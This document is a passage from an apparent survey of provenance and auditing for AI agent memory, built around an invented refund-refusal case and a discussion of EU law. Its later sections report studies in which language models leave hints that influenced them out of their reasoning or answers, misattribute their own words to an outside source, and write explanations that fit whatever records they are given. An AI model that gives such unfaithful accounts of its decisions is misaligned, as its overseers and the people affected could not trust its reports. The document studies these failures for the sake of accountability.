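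Both systems depend on the problem solver to report its reasons correctly, which is much harder for a language model than for a program that applies explicit rules. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to memory entries written in ordinary language, but it can't yet work out the links between entries from the text and takes them from the benchmark's annotations instead.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, had a language model write the links. Their agent publishes items such as software libraries and remembers which ones have passed a check. A library may pass because a component it uses passed, and that component may have passed because its signing key was valid. Weeks later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The entry saying that the library passed was true when the agent wrote it, and the user's message doesn't mention the library.

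In the Tether system, the writer model links each result to the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads a result, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything the result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the code changes the result's status from "passed" to "unsettled", much as Doyle's system would mark a belief as "out".

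When the agent stored its memory as separate facts, it published 62% of the items that had a failure earlier in the chain. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks.

All the conversations were simulated. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same session as the check, which made the links easy to record, and the writer model recorded 99.8% of them. When the dependencies came up in a different session, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing items. A missing link leaves an outdated result in place, so the method's safety depends on how thoroughly the writer model records links.

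### Zep and Graphiti: every fact linked to its records

Zep and its library Graphiti store each message, document or data record unchanged as an "episode". As a language model extracts facts, the system links each fact to the episodes that contributed to it, so nobody has to reconstruct the links from logs later.

When the model decides that J. Smith and John Smith are the same person, the merged entry keeps the links from both. A buyer could then see that the information about Smith's authority to approve discounts came from the older email, not from the call about his new department. The system also adds any later record that repeats or contradicts a fact to that fact's list of sources. A program traces a fact by following the fact's links back to the episodes.

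Zep gives no accuracy figures for the links, but other researchers have tested what agents do with the facts. In the Tether experiments, an agent using Graphiti published 8.7% of the items that had a failure further up the chain, compared with 42% for Mem0. It did this mostly by checking again, an average of 0.83 times per item. When dependencies came up in separate sessions and the agent was told to rely on memory, it published 26%.

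Graphiti marks a fact as no longer valid when new information contradicts it, but a revoked key doesn't contradict the statement that a library passed. Tracing the statement to its source doesn't reveal the problem, because the source episode correctly records that the library passed that day. An agent in this position needs to know both where the result came from and which other facts it depends on.

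### From Lossy to Verified: summaries first, raw text when needed

A raw record can also help the agent, if the agent opens it at the right times. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present TierMem, a system built for this purpose. They start from the problem that a writer model has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question. In their example, a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", and someone later asks whether a snack is safe.

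TierMem divides the conversation into pages of about 1,000 tokens and never changes them. A language model writes short summaries of each page, and TierMem links them to the page. To answer a question, TierMem retrieves summaries, and a small trained model called a router decides whether they are sufficient. If not, TierMem reads the linked pages first and then searches the others, for up to three rounds. It can save what it finds as a new or revised summary with links to the supporting pages.

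Zhu and colleagues tested the system themselves, with GPT-4.1-mini as the main model:

| Test | Summaries only | Router chooses | Raw pages every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: correct answers | 75.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| LoCoMo: input tokens per question | 260 | 3,980 | 7,398 |
| LoCoMo: seconds per question | 1.2 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval: correct answers | 67.8% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| LongMemEval: input tokens per question | 380 | 4,895 | 7,298 |

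The paper reports that the router saves 54% of input tokens on LoCoMo, but that figure excludes the tokens the router itself reads. Including them, as the table does, lowers the saving to 46%. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, the router scored 74.4%, slightly below the 75.6% for summaries alone, so going back to the raw text doesn't help with every kind of question.

The lineage links can help an agent answer questions as well as help people investigate the agent. In one comparison, accuracy on the questions sent to the raw pages rose from 77.5% to 81.7% when the system used the links instead of searching all the raw pages by keyword. Overall accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.1%, a modest gain of about 23 questions out of 1,540.

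The router identified 71.7% of the LoCoMo questions that needed the raw text. Of the 378 questions answered incorrectly using summaries alone, it answered 96 from summaries that lacked the evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues give the count as 148 out of 431 and don't explain the difference.

Missing uncertainty may be especially hard for a router to detect. A summary that mentions a book recommendation without the title is obviously incomplete, but "delivery slipped from April to June" looks like a full answer to a question about delivery, with no sign that the original email said "probably". The researchers trained the router to open the raw pages when a summary lacks attribution or exact values. However, the training labels were based on whether the summaries alone had answered a question correctly and completely, so the router would learn to detect a missing "probably"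 only if some of the answers depended on that word.

The main tests didn't use the step that saves new summaries. In a separate test, the system went through the same questions three times and, after each pass, saved what it had found. Average token use per question fell from 3,958 to 2,419, while accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.5%. Real users rarely repeat all their questions, so their token use would probably fall less.

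### MEMIR: evidence, cues and claims kept apart

TierMem's summaries are still ordinary text, in which an observation and an inference can look the same. MEMIR, the system by Jin and colleagues, gives them different types. Evidence consists of exact passages from the conversation. Cues are names, dates and topics that help a search find the right place. Claims are short facts written by a language model, and only they count as statements that may be true. Every cue or claim x must satisfy

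sup(x) ≠ ∅ and sup(x) ⊆ S

where sup(x) is the set of passages it cites and S is the set of all stored passages. In other words, it has to cite at least one passage, and the passage has to exist.

A search can match any of the three types, but evidence and cues reach the answering model only through a claim linked to them. The model receives each claim with its passages and dates, and is instructed to report insufficient evidence when the material doesn't answer the question. MEMIR keeps conflicting claims separate when they arrive, without merging or rewriting them. In one example, someone plans something for 3 p.m. and later moves it to 4 p.m. The search finds both claims, and a language model chooses the later one as the answer and keeps the earlier one as background.

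The rule for sup(x) guarantees that each claim cites a passage, but the passage may not support the claim. If the writer model misses a fact, the passage containing it is still in the store, but the program discards that passage during a search because no claim leads to it. TierMem could still find the fact in its raw pages.

Jin and colleagues report the following scores from their own tests, with GPT-4.1-mini answering and GPT-4o-mini grading. BEAM-100K is a benchmark with 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each:

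| Test | MEMIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: questions about one fact | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| LoCoMo: questions about time | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| LoCoMo: questions that combine several facts | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| BEAM-100K: average | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| BEAM-100K: resolving contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |

The improvement on contradictions is to be expected when claims are kept with their sources, although 32.3 is still a low score. MEMIR did worse when it had to combine facts, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the answering model still has to do most of that reasoning. Both benchmarks grade answers, so the scores don't measure how often the cited passages support the claims.

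These scores aren't safely comparable with TierMem's. On LoCoMo's questions about time, Jin and colleagues list Mem0 at 56.9%, while Zhu and colleagues list it at 70.7%. The test conditions must have differed to produce such a large gap for the same product.

### What happens when a source goes

Graphiti's rule for deleting facts can go wrong even when every link is correct. If E(f) is the list of records behind fact f, and D is the set of deleted records, the fact stays as long as E(f) contains at least one record that is not in D. Suppose the firm deletes the email of 4 May, email-12, under its retention policy:

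| Fact | Records | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier assembles its pumps in Leeds | email-12 | Deleted |
| The Leeds plant closes for the first half of August | call-31, notice-8 | Kept |
| The supplier can't ship pumps in early August | email-12, call-31 | Kept |

The first two results are right. The third is wrong, because call-31 doesn't mention pumps and can't support the fact alone. De Kleer's label for this fact would be {{email-12, call-31}}, and deleting the email would invalidate the only set of records that supports the fact. Neither a plain list of records nor the tags on them can show that the fact needs both.

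One of the two limits that Zep reports in its own design is the problem of outdated summaries mentioned earlier. In this example, the summary could still describe the supplier as assembling pumps in Leeds.

The other limit is that a fact already marked as no longer valid stays that way. In the earlier example of payment terms, a September email changed the period from 60 days to 30. If the supplier sent that email by mistake and the firm deletes it, Graphiti removes the 30-day fact but doesn't restore the 60-day one. The store then has no current payment term. Doyle's system can handle this case because it allows a belief to hold unless there is evidence against it, so removing the evidence restores the belief.

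Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured how much incorrect material remains when a program deletes only the directly extracted facts, a simpler cleanup than Graphiti's. The test used 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers. Claude Sonnet built a knowledge graph from the abstracts, with merged entities and summaries, and fixed rules added further relations. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that the model did not produce when the retracted papers were left out. Deleting the extracted facts reduced this only to 28.0%, because most of the incorrect material was in the relations and summaries built on those facts.

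Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would remove the retracted material, but it would also introduce unrelated changes, because the model never builds the same graph twice. Two graphs built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common. A graph built without the retracted papers differed from the original in 6,248 items. Apart from the removed material, nobody could tell which changes were due to the retractions and which to chance.

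### What a lineage link does not prove

A lineage link usually records what the writer model was shown, which may differ from what shaped the sentence it wrote. TierMem, for example, links a summary to a whole page, though the model may have used only one line of it. A model can also add something it learned in training, which no link records. In MEMIR, the writer model names its own sources, which makes the links more specific, but it may name the wrong ones.

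*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a writer can leave out earlier evidence that supports an entry, and that individually well-supported facts may not justify a statement that combines them. For example, the entry about pump shipments could reach the wrong conclusion with both links correct. Even if the supplier assembles its pumps in Leeds and the plant closes in August, there could be finished pumps in a warehouse.

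In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues separate influence from support for a similar reason. A false entry can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Testing whether a source influenced a sentence requires removing the source and seeing whether the model still writes the sentence.

Choudhary ran this test on links that the model wrote itself. For each item in the graph, Claude Sonnet listed the alternative sets of evidence that would each be enough to support it, in the same form as de Kleer's labels. Choudhary then deleted evidence, either by withdrawing the retracted papers or by removing every statement that used a particular type of relation. For each affected item, the model saw only the remaining evidence and said five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The table shows how often the labels predicted the result, leaving out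 unclear cases:

| Item and form of label | Retracted papers withdrawn | One type of relation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Merged entities | 68.4% | 84.6% |
| Summaries, one list for the whole text | 33.3% | 36.4% |
| Summaries, a list for each sentence | 100% | 87.6% |

The summary labels failed mainly because of how the program stored them. The model listed evidence for each sentence, but the program treated any one set of evidence as enough to support the entire summary. One sentence with a surviving source could therefore keep the whole summary in place. Every wrong label for a whole summary erred by keeping too much, which is harder to notice than deleting too much.

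The first column for whole summaries covers only seven summaries, one of which was unclear. Across ten more random deletions, the labels were wrong 41% of the time, which is better than the table suggests but still poor. With a label for each sentence, the program could save part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries by deleting only the unsupported sentences.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the remaining sources support the text, because the model might reach the same conclusion from its training, as Choudhary acknowledges. This is acceptable if the aim is to reproduce what the system would have stored without the deleted source, but not if a person has asked the firm to erase what it learned about them.

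### What it costs to keep the record

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping raw text. A page of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, about the same as one embedding of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each. Keeping the raw page therefore adds about as much data as the embedding that makes one summary searchable. Images, audio and large tool outputs would change this estimate.

Reading the raw record costs far more than storing it. In the LoCoMo tests, answering from raw pages every time used about 28 times as many input tokens as answering from summaries. Building the structure also adds cost. Zep says that recording links costs little compared with the language model calls that build the graph, and that it cut the cost of those calls by 40% in six months. The 40% is the company's own figure, and the company gives no absolute cost. Jin and colleagues say that MEMIR's separate types add overhead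 when writing to memory, but they don't say how much.

Once the links exist, using them can take very little computation. Choudhary's program took 1 to 21 milliseconds to work out the effects of a deletion in a graph of 24,381 items, without calling a language model.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a raw record keeps everything the summary left out. The salesman's email might also mention a colleague's illness, which is irrelevant to any purchasing decision. TierMem's permanent pages make answers easier to check, but they conflict with a duty to erase data. If the firm deletes a page anyway, it also has to find every summary the page influenced. *MemShift* (2026) reports that withdrawing someone's consent requires knowing what each derived entry actually depends on, and that a log of what the model read only approximates this. Links can help with some of this work, but Zep notes that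 a firm still needs its own process for handling requests, checking the result and keeping an audit trail.

A firm may also want to control who sees a source, for example by letting auditors see the original email while the agent sees only the extracted fact. Zep makes this possible because it can apply access rules to facts according to the tags on their sources.

### What products keep

For someone investigating an entry, the useful features are the raw source, a link from each fact to that source, a history of edits, and dates. Zep describes all four in its own product, although for facts the history takes the form of outdated versions and the records that ended them. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, compares several others:

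| Product | What an update does | What remains of the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | Keeps the old fact and marks when it ended | Raw records, linked to each fact, with dates |
| Mem0 | Overwrites or deletes the old fact | "Lost on update" |
| Supermemory | Adds links that a language model infers | The source passage |
| Hindsight | Merges entries, and the newest version wins | A link from each fact to its source |
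| ByteRover | Logs each operation | A record for each entry |

Every row comes from a party with an interest in the comparison. The entries describe how each system should work, and none measures how often a user can trace a fact back to the right source.

The June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues rates a different selection. "Partial" means that a function works indirectly or only for some kinds of memory, and "exposed" means that the information is available but the system doesn't act on it. These are six of its eleven rows:

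| System | Writing | Retrieval | Conflicts | Outdated entries | Checking against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| MemGPT | Full | Full | Exposed | Exposed | None |
| Mem0 | Full | Full | Exposed | Partial | Partial |
| A-MEM | Full | Full | Exposed | Partial | None |
| Fides and NeuroTaint | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
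| Agent-Sentry | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full |

Mem0 has full support for writing entries, but *Agent Zero Memory* reports that Mem0 loses an entry's origin when it updates the entry. Both can be true, since a system can have a well-documented way to write entries and still overwrite their sources. Someone choosing a product for its records of origin should therefore check whether it keeps them when it updates an entry.

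The survey finds that no memory system in its table fully handles conflicts or checks entries against evidence. The table doesn't include Zep, which might have done better on conflicts because it records what ended each fact. It also leaves out LangMem and the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it provides little information about the assistants most people use. It doesn't rate MemGPT's successor, Letta, separately. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second rater.

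The best-rated systems (Fides, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry) are security tools that observe an agent from outside while it works. They can show how the agent used a memory entry in the current session, but not the entry's earlier history. Such a tool might show that the entry "This supplier is unreliable" influenced October's shortlist, but not that it began as a salesman's warning in March.

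## Explaining a decision that rested on memory

To explain why the purchasing agent dropped its supplier in October, the firm would need to know what the memory store contained at the time, which entries the agent retrieved, which of those changed the decision, and where they came from. Each of these questions needs a different record, so a firm can answer one completely and still be unable to answer the others.

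### Four questions about a refused refund

In an invented case, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its policy is to refund anything that breaks within 30 days unless the agent suspects abuse. In February, two parcels to one customer came back undelivered, and an employee wrote in ticket-88, "Two parcels came back. We probably printed the wrong address." The agent's memory entry about her then developed as follows:

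| Date | Event | Text of entry 17 afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | A model extracts a fact from ticket-88 | "Two parcels came back from this customer." |
| 30 June | Consolidation | "This customer often returns goods." |
| 14 October | She asks for a refund on a kettle that broke after three weeks. The agent retrieves entry 17 and four others, and refuses | Unchanged |
| 20 October | Consolidation, after she objects | "This customer often returns goods and disputes decisions." |

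In November she complains to a manager, who has to explain the refusal.

| Question | Record that answers it | Answer with the record | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the store contain on 14 October? | Every version of each entry, with its record time | "This customer often returns goods." | Only the wording of 20 October |
| Which entries did the agent retrieve? | A log of each search, with the versions it returned | The June version of entry 17, and four others | Unknown |
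| Which of them changed the decision? | A saved copy of everything the model received, for running the decision again | Without entry 17, the agent usually grants the refund | A guess |
| Where did that entry come from? | Lineage links through every rewrite, and the raw records | Ticket-88, which blames the shop's own label | An entry dated 20 October with no source |

With all four records, the manager can see that the refusal was based on the shop's own mistake. Without them, the manager finds an entry about a customer who returns goods and disputes decisions. That entry seems to justify the refusal, but the dispute it mentions is the customer's objection to that refusal.

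The entry's wording on 14 October can be recovered if the store keeps old versions with the times they were recorded, as in the table about John Smith's department. The search log must include the version as well as the entry's number, because entry 17 now contains different text. If a model condenses the results before the agent reads them, the log must also include the condensed text. Repeating the search in November is a poor substitute for the log because the store has changed since October, and if the ranking favors recently used entries, the October search itself changed the order.

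To find out whether an entry changed the decision, the manager can have the agent decide again without it:

effect = P(refusal with the entry) − P(refusal without it)

A model's output varies, so the test needs several runs with entry 17 and several without it. If the agent refuses in 18 of 20 runs with the entry and in 3 of 20 without it, the entry raises the refusal rate by 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. These runs need the exact text the model received in October, the same tool results and the same model, which its provider may have withdrawn by November. If entry 17 has been reworded since October and only the latest wording remains, the test measures the effect of the new wording instead of the original.

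Removing one entry at a time can also miss entries that overlap. Suppose another entry mentioned suspected abuse. The agent might still refuse the refund if either that entry or entry 17 were removed, but grant it if both were. The number of combinations to test grows as quickly as it did for the possible sources of an extracted fact, so testing a long list thoroughly takes many runs.

Researchers can make this kind of comparison more cleanly in an experiment. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) assigns a random outcome to a scripted decision and has a model write a lesson from it. Readers that run on the same model then receive identical evidence and differ only in the memory item, so any systematic difference in their choices must come from that item.

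A list of retrieved entries can't replace such a test. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes an agent that stores corrections to its failed actions. Records that matched the current situation changed an average of 0.29 actions each, so most of them changed nothing. When the experimenters assigned records to the wrong situations, the records still changed 0.21 actions each, including 0.17 changed for the worse. An investigator therefore can't rule out an entry just because it concerns a different situation.

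### What a log can and cannot show

In their June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues classify the relations in an agent's history partly by how someone can establish them. Four of their nine relations are enough for the refund:

| Relation | In the refund case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The program gave entry 17 to the model | The program logs it |
| Generation | The model produced the refusal | The program logs it |
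| Dependence | The refusal would have been different without entry 17 | Remove or change the entry and run the decision again |
| Support | Ticket-88 justifies the claim that the customer often returns goods | Someone reads both texts and judges |

Here the first three claims are true but the claim of support is false, so the decision depended on an entry that nothing justified. Saying that an entry was used is a weaker claim than saying that the decision depended on it. The program gave the model all five entries, and the log would look the same if four of them had made no difference to the decision.

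A more detailed log would not close this gap, because a log describes only the run that took place. Establishing that a decision depended on a memory also requires knowing what the model would have done without it. A record of every token would show that the model received the words "often returns goods" and later refused, but a model that would have refused anyway could leave the same record. The one exception is a step that the program itself starts in response to an event, such as a retry after an error, where the log shows directly why the step happened.

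More logging can't establish whether a source supports a memory entry, because support doesn't depend on what happened during the run. Ticket-88 would fail to justify entry 17 even if no agent had ever read it. Judging support also requires a standard. Two reviewers who agree about what happened may disagree about whether two returns count as "often", and Wang and colleagues warn that results won't be reproducible unless reviewers set the threshold in advance.

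They therefore recommend logging each step, not each token, and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun decisions and on written rules for reviewers. The log of each step still has to be detailed, because a rerun needs the full text given to the model and the model's version and settings. Many logs omit some of this.

A customer also has to trust whoever keeps the log. Wang and colleagues found no description of tamper-evident records in the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. The shop that refused the refund could edit its log afterward, and nobody outside the shop would know. Cryptographic signatures could reveal such changes, but a signed log can still contain a wrong judgment about which information supports which conclusion.

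### MemTrace: finding the step that went wrong

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of this investigation in *MEMTRACE*. Their method starts from a wrong answer and looks for the step in the memory system that caused it.

They first add tracing statements to the memory system's code, so that every run produces a graph with two kinds of node. Variables are pieces of content, such as a message, an entry, a prompt or an answer. Operations are the steps that read and produce them, such as extraction, merging or search. When an operation rewrites an entry, the new version gets its own node and the old one stays. In the refund case, one path through the graph would be:

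ticket-88 → extraction → entry 17 (February) → consolidation → entry 17 (June) → search → prompt → answering → refusal

A chronological log would contain the same steps with months of unrelated events between them. The graphs are still large, averaging 2,263 nodes and 3,614 links, and the logs are more than a million tokens long.

The aim is to find what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation is a candidate if its output is wrong and every operation upstream of it worked correctly. To test whether it is decisive, one imagines replacing its output with the right one and having every later operation work perfectly. If the final answer would then be right, the operation is decisive. When several operations qualify, the earliest is the culprit:

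o* = arg min tₒ, for o in D

Here D is the set of decisive operations and tₒ is the time at which operation o ran.

For the refund, this would be the extraction of 12 February, which dropped the remark about the wrong address. The June consolidation added to the error by recording two parcels as a habit, but its input was already faulty. The definition therefore shows where to start a repair but doesn't measure how much each step contributed. It also doesn't identify a step when two independent faults each spoil the result, because correcting either one alone wouldn't fix it. Deng and colleagues extend the definition to sets of operations for such cases but haven't built a method for finding those sets.

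The perfect later run in the definition is hypothetical. Deng and colleagues don't rerun anything, because repairing an early operation could mean processing hundreds of later interactions again. Even then, a later operation might fail for its own reasons and hide the effect of the repair. They therefore label dependence by informed judgment rather than by measuring it.

To test the method, the researchers ran four systems on conversations from three benchmarks and collected 1,514 errors. The systems were two products, Mem0 and EverMemOS, a program that searches stored conversation text, and one that keeps the conversation in a 32,000-token window. Five team members labeled the errors, with three people on each case, until they had 40 failures per system, or 160 in all. If there was no majority, they discussed the case until they agreed.

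Even people who knew the systems well found the labeling difficult. Two annotators disagreed in 3% to 46% of cases, depending on the pair. The annotators also set aside 67 apparent failures because the benchmark's answer or evidence was faulty, and three because the automatic grader had made a mistake. So 30% of the 230 cases with a final label were not failures of the memory system.

Deng and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to find the faulty operation. One reads the most recent 600,000 tokens of the log all at once, a method that also failed to find the false policy in half the cases in *The Misattribution Gap*. MemTrace starts from messages that are probably relevant and follows the graph forward. A variant, MemTrace-OBS, removes the links and searches the operations as text, much as a coding agent searches files. With GPT-5.4, they identified the right operation in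 these shares of cases:

| Memory system | Whole log at once | Following the graph | Searching the operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept in the window | 0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Search over stored text | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| All four | 18.8% | 38.1% | 46.3% |

Searching did best overall, finding the right operation in about 46% of cases. It tends to lead the model to the last steps, where many of the faults in EverMemOS and in the search over stored text occur. Deng and colleagues argue that following the graph suits Mem0 better because more of its faults arise during extraction and updating. The table offers little support for this, since the difference for Mem0 is fewer than two cases out of 40. Searching also used fewer tokens, about 0.3 million per case compared with 1.9 million. With the smaller GPT-4.1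 mini, no method found the right operation in more than about 14% of cases.

All of this assumes that the investigator knows the correct answer. MemTrace chooses its starting points by searching for messages that resemble the question and the correct answer together. The shop's manager has no such answer, because whether the customer deserved a refund is what is in dispute. Deng and colleagues tested only this search step without the correct answer. The top eight results contained 70.3% of the relevant messages when the search included the correct answer, 62.2% when it included the system's own wrong answer instead, and 59.5% when it used the question alone. The complete method would probably find the faulty operation less often without the correct answer.

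An investigator is more likely to succeed when they start with the relevant messages. On the three systems that don't keep the conversation in their context window, giving MemTrace these messages raised its success rate from 44.2% to 54.2%. Adding a short description of how the memory system works raised it to 58.3%. In practice, lineage links could identify the relevant messages, if the links are correct.

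Even imperfect results can help a developer. When Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting all the prompts without this information instead lowered the score to 44.7%. The findings also showed patterns in Mem0's faults. In one update, Mem0 moved an event from August to October, although the wording stayed nearly the same. In another, it turned a note about a new tennis racket from a downtown store into one about improving the user's game, and lost the store. A language model wrote this summary of the faults, and Deng and colleagues warn that some details may be wrong.

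A developer who is fixing the most common faults can tolerate many wrong diagnoses, but explaining one refusal to a customer requires the right diagnosis for that case. A method that is right less than half the time can only help a person decide where to look.

### Whether an agent can explain itself

The manager's quickest option is to ask the agent why it refused. But by November, the model can only read whatever records the program gives it and write an explanation that fits them. If those records include the latest wording of entry 17, the explanation may well cite the customer's habit of disputing decisions.

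An explanation written at the time of the decision avoids this problem, but it can still be wrong about where the information came from. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of human source memory for six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. For each pair of words, the model either repeated a second word it was given or came up with one itself. It then had to identify whether a word had come from outside or from itself.

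When the question came right after each pair, every model recognized all of its own words. When the questions came later in the conversation, after the whole list, the results were much worse:

| Condition | Own words recognized | Supplied words recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Questions after the whole list | 38% | 76% |
| The same, with feedback after each answer | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute their own words to the outside source, and one version of Gemma 3 did this with all its words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed this tendency on average, but the models were still only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. After the delay, their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

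Single words are much simpler than facts about a customer, and newer models may do better. But an agent that makes the same mistake could say an employee had reported that the customer often returns goods, when the agent had concluded this itself. Memory entries could be even harder to attribute than the words in this test, because the lists were short and nobody had rewritten the words before the questions.

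An explanation can also leave out something that influenced the decision. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses two kinds of hint, a sentence reporting a Stanford professor's opinion and a metadata field containing an answer. The manager in the refund case applies the same logic by comparing decisions with and without entry 17.

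Reasoning models often fail this test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that such models mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The same researchers found that models mention a direct suggestion more often than a metadata field. A memory entry that a program inserts into the prompt is probably more like the metadata field, although none of these tests used agent memory.

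The result also depends on which text the investigator reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers:

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A shop that saves only the message to the customer would lose nearly all of these mentions. The rates for the reasoning are far above the 20% from 2025, and differences in the models, hints and grading may explain part of the gap. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic graders rated the same reasoning as faithful in 69.7% and 82.6% of cases overall.

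An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate for one small Gemma model rose to almost 90% with 16 samples, though two other models stayed below 50%. The paper argues that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a model can't write down everything that affected its answer.

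Even so, an incomplete explanation can mislead an investigator. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases in which an outdated memory still affects an agent's answer even though the agent recognizes the newer one. Such an agent could accurately report that it used the newer entry but leave out the older one's influence. The manager therefore has to test entry 17 even if the shop's agent doesn't mention it, though a mention is a good reason to test it first.

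### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs and explanations only for some uses of AI. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

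Article 12 doesn't mention agent memory. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must identify the reference database that the system checked, but they don't have to include a copy of the database as it stood at the time. Writing, rewriting and retrieving memory entries could count as events that an agent system must log, because they affect the agent's behavior. But a log line stating that the agent updated entry 17 might satisfy the article without preserving the entry's earlier wording.

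The minimum period is also short compared with the life of a memory entry. With a six-month minimum, the shop could delete the log of the February extraction in August, two months before the refusal. The entry would remain, with no record of how it was created.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in an organization's decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of systems in most of the Annex III categories. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't say whether the explanation must include the memory entries behind the decision. If one entry decided the matter, an explanation that omits it would hardly be meaningful, but the article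 doesn't require the organization to trace that entry to its source.

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 12, which requires logs, is therefore not yet binding. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter that was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the postponement doesn't extend to that chapter, people could have this right more than a year before anyone has a duty to keep the logs.

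Neither article would normally help the customer with the broken kettle, because Annex III covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, not ordinary refunds. Annex III would cover the same agent design if a bank used it to assess whether someone can repay a loan.

She may get further with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 15 lets people request the personal data a firm holds about them, which here includes entry 17. If the firm didn't collect the data from the person, it must also provide any available information about the source. This is closer to a duty to disclose provenance than anything in Articles 12 and 86 of the AI Act, but it covers only available information. If the shop has overwritten the June wording and lost the link to ticket-88, it can show her an entry about a customer who disputes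 decisions and truthfully say it doesn't know where the entry came from.
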